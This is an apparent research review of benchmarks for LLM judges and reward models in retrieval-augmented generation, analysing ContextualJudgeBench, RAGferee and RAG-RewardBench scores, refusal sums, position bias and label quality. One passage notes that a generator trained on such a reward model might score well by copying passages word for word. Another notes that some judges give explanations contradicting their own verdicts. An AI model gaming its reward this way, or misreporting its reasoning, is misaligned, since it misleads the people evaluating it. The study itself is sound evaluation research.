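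| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 + 26.4 = 100.8 | 8.4 + 88.4 = 96.8 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 + 32.4 = 120.0 | 69.6 + 36.8 = 106.4 |
| o1 | 96.0 + 48.4 = 144.4 | 94.8 + 47.2 = 142.0 |

Among the eleven trained judges, only SFRJudge-70B has a sum clearly above 100. Atla-Selene-8B's sum is just above 100, but its standard error is about 4 points, with 250 pairs per split. Seven of the nine general-purpose models exceed 100, and DeepSeek-R1, at 144.0, nearly ties o1. If the splits had been true crossed pairs, o1's sum would mean it judged at least 44.4% of them correctly under both contexts.

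Atla-Selene-8B shows why a single refusal score is a poor guide. It usually picked the answer when the prompt listed all the criteria, but usually picked the refusal when the prompt named refusal validity, including on questions that the context answered. Its score on unanswerable questions rose by 62 points, yet the sum of its two scores fell slightly. The new prompt changed which kind of response it favoured but did not improve its ability to tell when a refusal was right. Llama-3.1-8B favoured refusals even more strongly and did not pick the answer in both orders on any answerable question.

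Training a model as a judge can also shift this preference. Xu and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B into SFRJudge-8B raised its score on answerable questions from 28.0% to 70.8% but lowered it on unanswerable ones from 43.2% to 22.0%. They suspect that the training data contained few good refusals, which would teach a model that an attempted answer is nearly always better.

A judge that uses the context can still have a sum below 100, because every verdict that changes with the order lowers the sum. Averaging accuracy over the two orders would avoid this problem, since the averages of a judge that ignores the context sum to exactly 100 on matched splits, however strongly it favours one position. Xu and colleagues give single-order scores by split for only a few models. SFRJudge-70B, which they describe as having no position bias, scored 92.4% and 46.0% in its better order. These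 sum to 138.4 rather than 120.0, which suggests that it used the context more than the lower sum implies.

A sum above 100 has its own weakness, because the two splits use different questions and sources of responses. The answerable questions come from the LFRQA dataset, with ready-made answers and contexts averaging 1,444 tokens. The unanswerable ones come from FaithEval, with answers that a language model invented and contexts averaging 418 tokens. A judge might reject the invented answers because they look worse. In one pair, the question is how much lower New Hampshire's largest lake sits than Lake Kanasatka, and the context gives no elevations. The rejected response admits that this information is missing but then uses "typical elevations" to estimate a difference of 6 feet, so a judge could detect the problem from the response alone.

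MiniCheck is built to compare a text with a document, yet it scored 20.4% on the unanswerable split, far below its chance level of 50%. This is probably because an invented answer often restates much of the context, while a refusal mainly lists things the context lacks. A scorer can therefore use the context on every pair and still score poorly on this split.

### Whether judges applied the right criterion

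A correct verdict may rest on the wrong reason, as in the NBA example. Xu and colleagues checked for this in six models that explain their verdicts. GPT-4o read the explanation for every correct verdict and judged whether the choice was based mainly on the intended criterion. Counting only verdicts that passed this check lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 points on average. The models mostly gave the right kind of reason when judging refusals and faithfulness, and more of the loss came from completeness and conciseness.

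This check is limited because GPT-4o was given the explanation but not the context or the responses. If a judge wrote that response B contained an unsupported claim, GPT-4o could confirm that the judge had cited faithfulness, but not whether the claim was unsupported. The explanation may also not reflect how the judge reached its verdict. Tang and colleagues found that, on long inputs, some judges gave explanations that contradicted their own verdicts.

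Naming the relevant criterion, which should help if judges were failing because the four-part order confused them, raised o1's average from 55.3% to 63.1% and SFRJudge-70B's from 51.4% to 55.6%. But almost all of o1's gain came from the two conciseness splits. On conciseness in question answering, its score rose from 15.3% to 64.3%, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 15.7% to 90.6%. On faithfulness, o1 gained 0.8 points in question answering and 2.0 in summarization. The shorter prompt also told judges that a response shouldn't contain more or less than the user asked for, which probably contributed to the conciseness gains.

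Xu and colleagues also tried prompting judges to state whether each response was faithful before choosing between them, but this had little effect. Having GPT-4o write a rubric for each question first worked better, raising its average from 45.8% to 51.4% and its refusal sum from 116.0 to 133.6. The same method slightly lowered the average of the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because its rubrics were poor.

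### Longer contexts and longer responses

Most of six strong judges became less accurate as the context grew. The exception, SFRJudge-70B, did slightly better on longer contexts. The longest fifth of the contexts ran from about 1,200 to 11,400 tokens. If the pairs are otherwise similar, a judge that ignored the context entirely should show no such decline, so the decline is weak evidence that the other judges were using the shorter contexts.

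However, the pairs also differ in task, labels, and context length. Contexts average 1,754 tokens in the split on faithful summaries and 414 in the one on faithful question answering. Length alone doesn't determine difficulty, since o1 scored twice as high on answerable refusals as on unanswerable ones, although the answerable ones had contexts more than three times as long.

Longer responses lowered judges' accuracy more than longer contexts did. Judges were also less accurate when the better response was much shorter than the other, especially when the gap exceeded 128 tokens. To limit this bias, most splits pair responses of similar length. This wasn't possible for conciseness in question answering, where the better response averages 116 tokens and the worse one 281.

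The models of 2025 had much more trouble with much longer inputs. Tang and colleagues tested judges on Long-RewardBench, which has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. On pairs of answers to questions about long documents, where chance is 50%, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% and OffsetBias, a judge with 8 billion parameters, scored 3.0%. Ignoring the documents can't by itself explain a score that far below chance. The score probably reflects missing or malformed verdicts, because OffsetBias's input window holds only 8,000 tokens.

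Tang and colleagues found more direct evidence of neglect in the reward models' attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its input. In long inputs, attention failed to connect the responses with the relevant parts of the context. The researchers then trained judges on long examples. To get reliable labels, they had a strong model judge the responses using only the relevant chunks, then added the irrelevant chunks back. The training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the document questions from 38.0% to 52.1%, still barely above chance.

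Long inputs also separate newer models that otherwise perform about equally well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 with decision models, which output a probability for each option without writing any text. On general benchmarks of response pairs, the strongest decision models did about as well as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but on long inputs they trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points.

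*LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026), which covers medical, legal and academic-review material, finds that strong judges also struggle to identify subtle reasoning errors in long contexts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that long responses are very hard to judge.

### Why voting did not help

Xu and colleagues took a majority vote either among three different judges or over ten verdicts sampled from a single judge. The three-judge vote rarely beat the strongest of the three, and repeated sampling made little difference.

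Voting works when the voters are usually right and make different mistakes. If three judges err independently, their majority is right on 65% of pairs when each judge is right on 60%, but on only 35% when each is right on 40%. Most of the judges in these votes had a consistent accuracy below 50%. Their agreement with one another barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best split, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

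Accurate judges don't gain much from voting either. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models checked solutions against a reference answer. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and a three-judge vote added 0.06 percentage points. Letting the judges debate lowered accuracy in every setup tested.

### Separating neglect from position bias and taste

Verdicts that change with the order of the responses are the easiest errors to isolate. Xu and colleagues report the share of pairs that a judge gets right in at least one order, which is 68.3% for o1 and 73.1% for OffsetBias. Subtracting consistent accuracy gives the share that it gets right in only one order, which is 13.0% for o1 and 40.5% for OffsetBias. Because o1 was wrong in both orders on 31.7% of pairs, position bias explains only a minority of its failures.

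Xu and colleagues suggest that the higher figure for OffsetBias may mean trained judges have greater potential. That seems too generous, because random guessing would be right in at least one order on 75% of pairs. Averaged over the two orders, OffsetBias was right on 52.9% of pairs and o1 on 61.8%.

Position bias also occurs in tasks without retrieved context. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) found that, on general preference benchmarks, swapping the responses changed 21.9% of the verdicts of a generative judge, Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.2% for a scalar reward model of similar size. A scalar model's stability doesn't show whether it uses the context, since it would be just as stable if it ignored the context.

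Conciseness errors occur mostly because judges apply a different standard of quality from the benchmark's. On the question-answering split, o1 picked the wordier response about two thirds of the time even in the response order where it was more accurate, and naming the criterion corrected much of this. The wrong choice on the New Hampshire lakes could have a similar cause, since a judge might detect that the context gives no elevations and still rate a rough estimate as more helpful than a refusal.

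Pairs of summaries that differ in faithfulness are the best place to look for judges neglecting the context. Even in the presentation order where it did better, o1 chose the less faithful summary in a third of the pairs, and naming faithfulness as the criterion raised its consistent accuracy only from 59.2% to 61.2%. Neither position bias nor confusion about the criteria explains many of these errors. Some of them may be disputable, because in some pairs the more faithful summary also contains unsupported statements. A judge that checked every sentence against a context of 1,754 tokens could miss an unsupported one or weigh two faults differently, and its verdict would look the same as that of a judge that never checked.

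## RAGferee: scalar reward models trained with and without the context

The judges in the original ContextualJudgeBench study were trained on few retrieved contexts, so their low scores don't show whether a reward model can learn to use one. To address that question, Coman and colleagues, in a paper presented in November 2025, built 4,000 preference pairs with contexts, trained four scalar models on them, and then trained the same four models without the contexts. The comparison is informative, but the two sets of training runs also differed in a second way, which makes the results harder to interpret.

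### From search questions to preference pairs

The questions come from MS MARCO, a public collection of about 800,000 search queries. Each query has ten short web passages, with labels for those that contributed to the answer. For 38% of the queries, no passage held the answer. Coman and colleagues discarded these as too easy and made harder unanswerable questions from the rest. They searched a separate corpus of about 10 million documents for the web page each contributing passage came from, and marked the question unanswerable if any of those pages was missing.

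About 29% of the remaining 500,000 questions became unanswerable in this way. Their other passages are often still on the right subject. For the museum question, this would mean keeping passages about the café and ticket prices but losing the one with the Thursday hours. A scorer therefore can't detect these cases just by checking whether the passages are on topic. The rule probably mislabels some questions, though, because a question with two contributing passages is labelled unanswerable if one is missing, even if the other is enough to answer it.

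The language model DeepSeek-V3 then corrected the grammar of each question and removed those that were unclear, harmful, based on a false premise or not seeking information. It sorted the rest by subject, complexity, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. The team sampled 50,000 questions across these categories, filling the rare ones first. As a result, simple factual questions fell from 66% of the pool to 25% of the final pairs.

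Fifteen openly licensed models answered the questions, with instructions to use only the passages and to say so if the passages didn't contain enough information. The bad answers in this dataset are therefore mistakes the models made under these instructions, whereas many of the bad answers in ContextualJudgeBench came from a model that was instructed to write bad answers.

DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer in three separate steps:

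| Label | Input besides the question and the answer | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | Whether the response attempts an answer |
| Eligibility | The dataset's reference answer | Whether the response does what the question asks |
| Factuality | The passages | Whether the passages support each sentence |

Only the factuality step includes the passages. Under its prompt, a sentence counts as supported only if the labeller can quote an excerpt that fully entails it.

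The rules for forming pairs depend on the type of question:

- If the question is answerable, the better response must be both eligible and factual. The worse one is either ineligible, or eligible but not factual.
- If the question is unanswerable, the better response is a refusal and the worse one attempts an answer.

The café answer from the museum example could pass the eligibility step, since it gives a closing time, and then lose on factuality. Coman and colleagues have in mind answers like this one, where the model relied on its own knowledge instead of the passages.

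They also balanced the pairs across the fifteen models. Each model wrote between 6% and 9% of the better responses and a similar share of the worse ones, so a reward model gains little by recognising a particular model's style. The result was 5,000 pairs, 10% of them on unanswerable questions. They used 4,000 for training, 500 for development and 500 for testing.

### Scores on ContextualJudgeBench

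Coman and colleagues trained four base models with the Bradley-Terry loss: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-Nemo with 12 billion and Mistral-Small with 24 billion. Training took 3 to 8 GPU-hours per model. They compared the trained models with four general scalar models from 2024, which received the same question, context and response as input. Skywork-Reward-8B in the table is a scalar model, unlike the generative judge Skywork-8B in the previous section. The last column adds the scores on answerable and unanswerable refusals.

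| Scalar model | Training pairs | Overall accuracy (%) | Refusal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 2.4 million | 50.1 | 78.8 + 12.4 = 91.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 2.4 million | 57.0 | 84.4 + 31.2 = 115.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 80,000 | 59.4 | 92.8 + 8.0 = 100.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 80,000 | 59.7 | 88.8 + 23.2 = 112.0 |
| RAGferee-7B | 4,000 | 70.0 | 92.8 + 66.4 = 159.2 |
| RAGferee-12B | 4,000 | 74.5 | 92.0 + 82.8 = 174.8 |
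| RAGferee-14B | 4,000 | 72.2 | 92.8 + 71.2 = 164.0 |
| RAGferee-24B | 4,000 | 75.2 | 92.4 + 81.6 = 174.0 |

Random guessing gives 50% here, so InternLM2-7B is at chance after training on 2.4 million pairs. The best general model scores 59.7%, about 10 points above chance, and the RAGferee models score 20 to 25 points above chance.

The refusal scores are a better measure of whether a model uses the context than overall accuracy is. Skywork-Reward-8B prefers an answer to a refusal nearly every time, so its accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions sum to 100.8, about what a model that ignored the context would get. RAGferee-24B prefers the answer on 92.4% of the answerable questions and the refusal on 81.6% of the unanswerable ones. If these were true crossed pairs, its sum of 174.0 would mean that it was right under both contexts at least 74% of the time.

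One of the answerable questions is "how to be a zero-bug programmer?" The context is a single joking reply that advises not coding at all, because bugs are unavoidable. The better response repeats this advice. The worse one refuses to answer because the context has no testing methods or code review strategies. Skywork-Reward-27B scored the refusal higher, which does sound more serious. RAGferee-24B scored the answer higher.

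On the two faithfulness splits, RAGferee-24B scored 87.2% for questions and 75.6% for summaries, compared with 83.2% and 70.4% for MiniCheck. Each split has only 250 pairs, so these leads of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. The difference is larger on unanswerable questions, where MiniCheck scored only 20.4%.

With 500 training pairs, about 50 of them presumably on unanswerable questions, the RAGferee models already beat most of the general scalar models. With 1,000 pairs they beat every model tested before, and accuracy peaked at 4,000. Five hundred examples seem too few to teach a model to compare a response with a document. More likely, the base models could already do this to some extent, and training changed what they reward.

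Franzone and colleagues tried something similar in 2026 with likelihood-based models. Before any further training, most of these models favoured shorter responses, so they did better on conciseness than on completeness or refusals. Training Ministral-8B on 1,600 of ContextualJudgeBench's pairs improved refusal, faithfulness and completeness on the held-out pairs, with the largest gain in refusal when the context was insufficient. RAGferee is a harder test of transfer because its training questions and answers come from a different source than the benchmark's.

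### Training without the context

When Coman and colleagues trained the same four models without the context, accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench fell to between 52.3% and 56.9%. Each model scored 16 to 20 points lower than it had with the context, which put it in the same range as the general scalar models. On the 500 held-out pairs from their own dataset, the models scored 77.4% to 83.4% when trained with the context and 51.4% to 55.2% when trained without it. A gap this large in all four models is unlikely to be noise.

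The next table gives the mean of the four models on each split of ContextualJudgeBench, in percent.

| Split | Trained with context | Trained without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 92.5 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 75.5 | 16.3 | 59.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 85.5 | 66.2 | 19.3 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 70.5 | 60.0 | 10.5 |
| Completeness, questions | 62.7 | 54.5 | 8.2 |
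| Completeness, summaries | 64.8 | 65.3 | −0.5 |
| Conciseness, questions | 76.9 | 48.1 | 28.8 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 54.9 | 46.6 | 8.3 |

Unanswerable refusals account for about 40% of the total difference. This makes sense because a model trained without passages has almost no way to determine when a refusal is right. The best it can do is learn which kind of response is usually preferred, and nine out of ten questions in this dataset are answerable.

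The four models trained without the context also provide a check on the refusal sum, which a model might raise above 100 just by recognising invented answers from their style. Their sums are 108.0, 100.0, 105.6 and 87.2, with a mean of 100.2. The spread is somewhat larger than sampling error would explain, so a difference of 10 or so from 100 isn't good evidence that a model uses the context. InternLM2-20B (115.6) and Skywork-Reward-27B (112.0) may use it a little, and the RAGferee models, at 159 to 175, clearly do.

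The 14B model trained without passages picked the more faithful answer on 74.0% of the question-answering pairs. Skywork-Reward-27B, the best of the general models on that split, got 76.8%. A faithfulness score in the mid-seventies on this split is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model checks answers against the passage.

Training with the context made no difference to completeness in summaries, and the labels for completeness are sometimes doubtful. In one question-answering pair, the question is which war was taking place in *Wonder Woman*. The context mentions the 2017 film and World War I, and a run of the comic book set in World War II. The response labelled worse gives World War I for the film, though it garbles the comic book's setting. The response labelled better discusses only the comic book. RAGferee-24B is scored as correct for choosing it, but many readers would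 choose the other one.

The whole comparison is confounded because the models trained with and without the context learned from different pairs as well as different inputs. For the runs without the context, Coman and colleagues also dropped the factuality label when choosing pairs, to imitate ordinary preference data, which has no such label. Coman's doctoral thesis, *Text-Graph Encoders and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (presented in December 2025), gives the comparison in the same form.

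The factuality label could affect even a model that never uses the passages. Longer answers have more sentences that could be unsupported, so choosing better responses by factuality should tend to favour short, plain answers, and a reward model can learn that preference from the responses alone. Conciseness in question answering, where the better response is typically less than half as long as the worse one, shows the second largest difference in the table, at 28.8 points. Judging whether an answer includes more than the question asked for shouldn't depend much on the passages, so I'd guess that a good part of that gain comes from the label.

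The refusal results don't have this problem to the same degree. The rule for unanswerable questions never used the factuality label, so it was the same in both sets of runs. A bias toward short answers also can't raise the refusal sum far above 100. The RAGferee models' own sums are therefore the strongest evidence that they use the context, since those sums don't depend on the comparison. Removing the context at test time also noticeably changes the models' accuracy on RAG-RewardBench, which the next section covers.

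One more training run per model would show how much of the remaining difference is due to the context. It would use the same 4,000 pairs, factuality label included, but with the passages deleted from the input. The dataset is public, so other researchers could do this. It is also unclear from the paper whether the models trained without passages were tested without them. If the test inputs did include passages, the unfamiliar format may have lowered these models' accuracy somewhat.

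### Scalar and generative versions of the same models

Coman and colleagues also used the 4,000 pairs to train generative judges, which read both responses and output only the letter of the better one. Training raised the 14B judge's consistent accuracy from 37.3% to 53.9% and the 12B judge's from 22.3% to 50.0%. The scalar versions of the same two models scored 72.2% and 74.5%.

RAGferee concludes that the generative versions are considerably less effective than the scalar ones and also worse than the general scalar models, the best of which scored 59.7%. But the scores aren't directly comparable, because the chance level is 25% for the generative judges and 50% for the scalar models.

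One way to compare them is to ask how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score each model covers:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

Corrected for chance, the 14B scalar model scores (72.2 − 50)/50 = 44.4% and the 14B generative model scores (53.9 − 25)/75 = 38.5%. The correction shrinks the gap between them from 18 points to 6. Skywork-Reward-27B, the best general scalar model, scores 19.4%, about half the generative model's score.

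This adjustment is crude because it treats a judge's errors in the two orders as if they were independent guesses. Accuracy averaged over the two orders would be better, because it is what a user would get by running the judge once in a random order, and it has the same 50% chance level as a scalar model's accuracy. The paper doesn't report this average, but consistent accuracy bounds it. If a judge is right in both orders on 53.9% of pairs, its average accuracy is between 53.9%, if it is wrong in both orders on all the other pairs, and 77.0%, if it is right in one order on each of them.

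| Base model | Generative, both orders right | Generative, possible average | Scalar | Generative, adjusted | Scalar, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.8 | 46.8 to 73.4 | 70.0 | 29.1 | 40.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 50.0 | 50.0 to 75.0 | 74.5 | 33.3 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9 | 53.9 to 77.0 | 72.2 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50.4 | 50.4 to 75.2 | 75.2 | 33.9 | 50.4 |

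The first conclusion, that the scalar versions are better at this task, almost certainly still holds. The 14B judge would match its scalar version only if it were wrong in both orders on just 9.5% of pairs, and the other three judges would need even lower rates. By comparison, o1 was wrong in both orders on 31.7%.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. The 14B judge would overtake Skywork-Reward-27B if its verdict depended on the order in 11.6% of pairs, and even o1's verdict depended on it in 13.0%. The other three judges would need between 18.6% and 25.8%, which is plausible for small models. The refusal sums are further evidence against the conclusion. After training, the four generative judges have sums between 136.4 and 151.6, well above any general scalar model's, and three of them slightly exceed o1's 144.4. Training on these pairs taught both scalar models and generative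 judges to use the context, at least on refusals.

The paper reports that its trained generative judges beat every earlier generative model except o1, but only the 14B judge does. The other three score slightly below SFRJudge-70B (51.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (51.9%). The paper also ranks the best general scalar models above o1, at 59.7% against 55.3%, but o1 scores 61.8% when averaged over both orders, which puts it slightly ahead. All four RAGferee scalar models still beat that score by 8 to 13 points, though much of their lead comes from conciseness, where o1 chooses wordier answers than the ones the benchmark labels as better.

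The generative judges had to give their verdict without writing any reasoning first. They might improve with different training, and Coman and colleagues suggest adding written reasoning or reinforcement learning as next steps.

### Doubts about the labels, and training a generator

All 4,000 pairs come from one dataset of short web searches. The models did worse on summaries than on questions, which the paper attributes to training only on questions and answers. DeepSeek-V3 both sorted the questions and labelled the answers, so the preference pairs contain any systematic errors it made. Coman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare its labels with human judgements. Good results on ContextualJudgeBench, which has different labels, suggest that the errors aren't severe. The in-domain scores of around 80% aren't evidence of this, because DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the test pairs.

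Two of the pairs printed in the paper look odd. In one, the question is how Oprah Winfrey built schools. The passages mention the graduates of her academy and a networking event, but not how she built anything. The worse response is fluent and adds a country and a founding year that aren't in the passages. The better response copies three passages word for word. Every sentence in it is supported, but it doesn't answer the question, and a refusal would have been more useful than either response.

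In the other pair, the question is where the body gets its air. The response labelled better begins with several paragraphs of a model's rambling working notes, including "Okay, so I need to figure out where the body gets the air". The one labelled worse is a tidy paragraph on the nose, windpipe and lungs. DeepSeek-V3 was told to ignore such notes and judge only the final answer, but the notes remain in the printed pair. A reward model trained on this pair learns to give the higher score to the response most users would find worse.

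Such pairs do have one advantage for training, because no model can get them right by preferring good writing. But they could cause trouble if a developer used the reward model to train a generator, which might learn to score well by copying out its passages, since every sentence would then have support. Coman and colleagues chose scalar models partly because they suit this use, but they didn't train a generator, and they describe the question as open.

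An earlier project, *RAG-Reward* (2025), did take that step. The team collected 35,000 preference pairs by having OpenAI's o3-mini compare responses on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution. Their reward model was right on more than 80% of held-out pairs, and they reported notable improvements in a generator trained with it. The 80% again doesn't establish that the reward model used the retrieved context, since three of the four criteria may be partly visible in the response itself. The generator's improvement is also hard to interpret if it was measured by something similar to the reward, because a generator that had only learned to look well sourced would improve on that measure too.

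## RAG-RewardBench: accuracy after the context is removed

The RAGferee models did well on ContextualJudgeBench but worse than ordinary reward models on an older benchmark, RAG-RewardBench. To find out why, Coman and colleagues deleted the retrieved documents from RAG-RewardBench and ran all the models again. The ordinary models lost only a few points, and the RAGferee models became more accurate. The team concluded that RAG-RewardBench may mostly measure general response quality. That is partly right, but in almost a quarter of its pairs the documents can mislead the judge, so deleting them makes those pairs easier.

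### The 1,485 pairs and their labels

Jin and colleagues released RAG-RewardBench in December 2024. They took questions mostly from existing question-answering datasets, fetched documents with six retrievers, including Google Search, and had 24 language models answer. The 1,485 resulting pairs fall into two groups, helpfulness and harmlessness. Each group has a general subset and two subsets for situations specific to RAG.

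| Group | Subset | Pairs | Which response should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | General | 262 | The more useful and accurate answer that is faithful to the documents |
| Helpfulness | Multi-hop reasoning | 306 | The one that reasons coherently across several documents |
| Helpfulness | Fine-grained citation | 361 | The one with precise, relevant quotations |
| Harmlessness | Safety and privacy | 155 | The one that doesn't pass on harmful content or private data |
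| Harmlessness | Abstention | 217 | The one that declines when the documents lack the answer |
| Harmlessness | Conflict | 184 | The true one, when some of the documents are false |

Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) scored the responses on criteria that included faithfulness, accuracy, relevance, informativeness, clarity and logic. Jin and colleagues dropped the questions on which the four disagreed, averaged the scores, and paired responses whose averages differed by one to two points. A response could therefore be preferred because it was clearer or more informative than an equally well supported one.

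To check the labels, a human annotator judged 50 pairs from each subset. The correlation with the models' labels was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect, and ranged from 0.74 on multi-hop reasoning to 0.92 on safety and privacy. The version that Jin and colleagues published in July 2025 instead reports kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.864 between the labels and human annotators and 0.828 among the annotators, so the labels match people's preferences about as well as people match one another. But people can prefer the same clear, detailed answers without checking them against the documents, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels depend on the context.

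### Results for 45 reward models

Jin and colleagues tested 45 models, all from 2024 or earlier. They averaged each generative judge's accuracy over both orders of the two responses, so chance accuracy is 50% for every kind of model.

Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a generative judge trained for the task, had the best score, 78.3%. The best scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 76.6%. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges scored lower, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 70.0%, GPT-4o at 69.2% and GPT-4o-mini at 59.5%. Likelihood-based models were near the bottom. Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B scored 55.1% and Mixtral-8x7B scored 54.4%.

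Jin and colleagues note that reward models score above 90% on general benchmarks, and they take the lower scores on RAG-RewardBench as a sign that RAG needs specialised reward models. The benchmark's construction probably also lowers the scores. They limited the gap between the two responses' scores to control the difficulty, and in their tests accuracy rose as the gap widened. They also told generative judges to choose the response that better followed the instructions and answered the question, and the prompt did not mention support in the documents.

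They then scored the pairs with nine generators trained for RAG, using the probability each generator gave to each response. The generators' accuracy was between 50.9% and 54.8%, at most 2.8 points above that of the models they were built from, so RAG training had hardly improved their ability to judge other models' answers.

Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to do better in best-of-N sampling. Two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 200 questions from two multi-hop datasets, and seven reward models each picked the best answer. Accuracy on the benchmark's multi-hop subset correlated with how much a reward model improved the answers, at 0.80 on average. With only seven reward models, a single correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. The test measured improvement by recall, the share of the reference answer's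 words that appear in the response. Recall is the same whether a correct answer came from the documents or from the generator's own knowledge, so this result doesn't establish that the reward models checked the documents.

### Deleting the documents

In 2025, Coman and colleagues scored all the pairs with and without the retrieved documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Scalar model | With context | Without context | Change |
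|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 67.3 | 64.1 | −3.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 68.7 | 65.1 | −3.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 71.6 | 67.1 | −4.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 74.1 | 70.0 | −4.1 |
| RAGferee-7B | 59.2 | 67.1 | +7.9 |
| RAGferee-12B | 60.5 | 63.3 | +2.8 |
| RAGferee-14B | 63.1 | 69.2 | +6.1 |
| RAGferee-24B | 61.5 | 67.9 | +6.4 |

Skywork-Reward-27B scores 24.1 points above chance with the retrieved documents and 20.0 points above chance without them, so it keeps 83% of its above-chance accuracy. The other three general models keep between 79% and 82%. By this measure, about four fifths of these models' above-chance accuracy doesn't depend on the retrieved documents.

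All four drops are smaller than the effect of the prompt's layout on one model's score. Jin and colleagues had tested the same four general models with the documents present, and InternLM2-7B scored 62.2%. It scored 67.3%, 5.1 points higher, when Coman and colleagues arranged the question and documents differently.

Accuracy also changes more on some subsets than it does overall, because the changes partly cancel out. The next table gives separate averages for the four general models and the four RAGferee models on each subset.

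| Subset | General, with context | General, without | RAGferee, with context | RAGferee, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, general | 77.6 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 70.2 | 61.5 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| Fine-grained citation | 63.9 | 57.9 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Safety and privacy | 73.4 | 92.6 | 50.3 | 89.9 |
| Abstention | 72.5 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Conflict | 68.6 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 68.9 |

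Without the documents, the general models lose 7.6 to 8.8 points of accuracy on the 929 helpfulness pairs and keep only 54% to 63% of their above-chance accuracy. On safety and privacy, the same models gain 10 to 27 points.

That gain makes sense because the retrieved text in a privacy pair includes personal data, which the losing response discloses. With the text present, the disclosure looks like a relevant, well-supported answer. The RAGferee models are especially vulnerable to this, probably because their training rewarded answers that the passages support and included no harmful questions. Their accuracy on this subset rises from no better than chance with the documents to about 90% without them.

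The conflict pairs are similar, since some of their documents are deliberately false. Together the two subsets have 339 pairs and account for the RAGferee models' entire average gain. On the other 1,146 pairs, deleting the documents lowers these models' accuracy by about 2 points.

Coman and colleagues reasoned that if the benchmark required the context, every model's accuracy would fall towards 50% without it. This is a fair prediction for the helpfulness pairs, but not for the 339 pairs with sensitive or false documents, because a judge misled by those documents should improve when they are removed.

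Another reason the abstention pairs are a poor test of context use is that the benchmark has no matching set of answerable questions, so a judge that always favours refusals does well with or without the documents. The RAGferee models, which were trained to prefer a refusal when the passages lack the answer, gain 7 points when the passages are removed. In 53 of the 217 pairs, the question rests on a false premise, which a judge might recognise without the documents.

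The losing answers in this subset also seem easy to reject. Skywork-Reward-8B was right on 74.7% of these pairs with the documents, but on only 8.0% of the unanswerable questions in ContextualJudgeBench, where a language model had written convincing false answers. In one pair that Jin and colleagues print, the question is who composed "I Bet". The losing response guesses Richard Rodgers because of a different song, "I Like to Recognize the Tune", and then admits that none of the sources mentions "I Bet", so a judge can tell without the documents that the answer is weak.

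### Why the drop has more than one explanation

The general models might lose little accuracy because they ignore the documents, because the pairs can be decided without them, or both. The removal experiment can't show how much each reason contributes.

Suppose a scorer gets 74 of 100 pairs right with the documents and 70 without them. The documents might settle all 30 pairs it gets wrong without them, in which case it neglects the documents, using them in only 4 of those pairs. Or they might settle only 4, with the other 26 mislabeled, in which case it uses the documents perfectly. The drop in accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. A judge that always used the documents would score 100% in the first case and 74% in the second. Its score on RAG-RewardBench is unknown, though the best published result shows that at least 78.3% is possible.

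The experiment rules out the extreme versions of both explanations. Skywork-Reward-27B is right on 70.0% of the pairs without documents, which means many pairs can be judged from the question, the responses and the model's own knowledge. The general models don't completely ignore the documents either. The changes in accuracy on the six subsets imply that deleting the documents changed at least 7% to 10% of the general models' verdicts and at least 10% to 15% of the RAGferee models' verdicts. Some of those changes may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the documents' content.

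Alloula and colleagues found that whether context appears to matter can depend on the dataset. Explaining the terms in a request did not significantly change their safety judges' accuracy on one set of prompts, but it consistently improved accuracy on another set, which they had built around novel information.

A reward model can judge some pairs without the documents by using its own knowledge. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) tested three language models, including GPT-5, on existing RAG benchmarks with no context, and they answered 31% to 78% of the questions correctly. One of those benchmarks, HotpotQA, supplied 81 of the pairs in RAG-RewardBench. The 2024 reward models presumably know less than GPT-5, but recognising the right answer to even a third of the questions would give them a considerable advantage.

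The paper also introduces a method for generating new questions that models can't answer from memory. On the paper's version of HotpotQA, GPT-5's accuracy without context was 1.4%. Preference pairs built on such questions would prevent a judge from relying on its own knowledge, but the judge could still pick the better-written response.

### The printed examples

Coman and colleagues attribute the problem to the benchmark's synthetic construction and suggest that its documents are often irrelevant or unhelpful for judging the responses. They give two example pairs as evidence, but one supports their explanation much better than the other.

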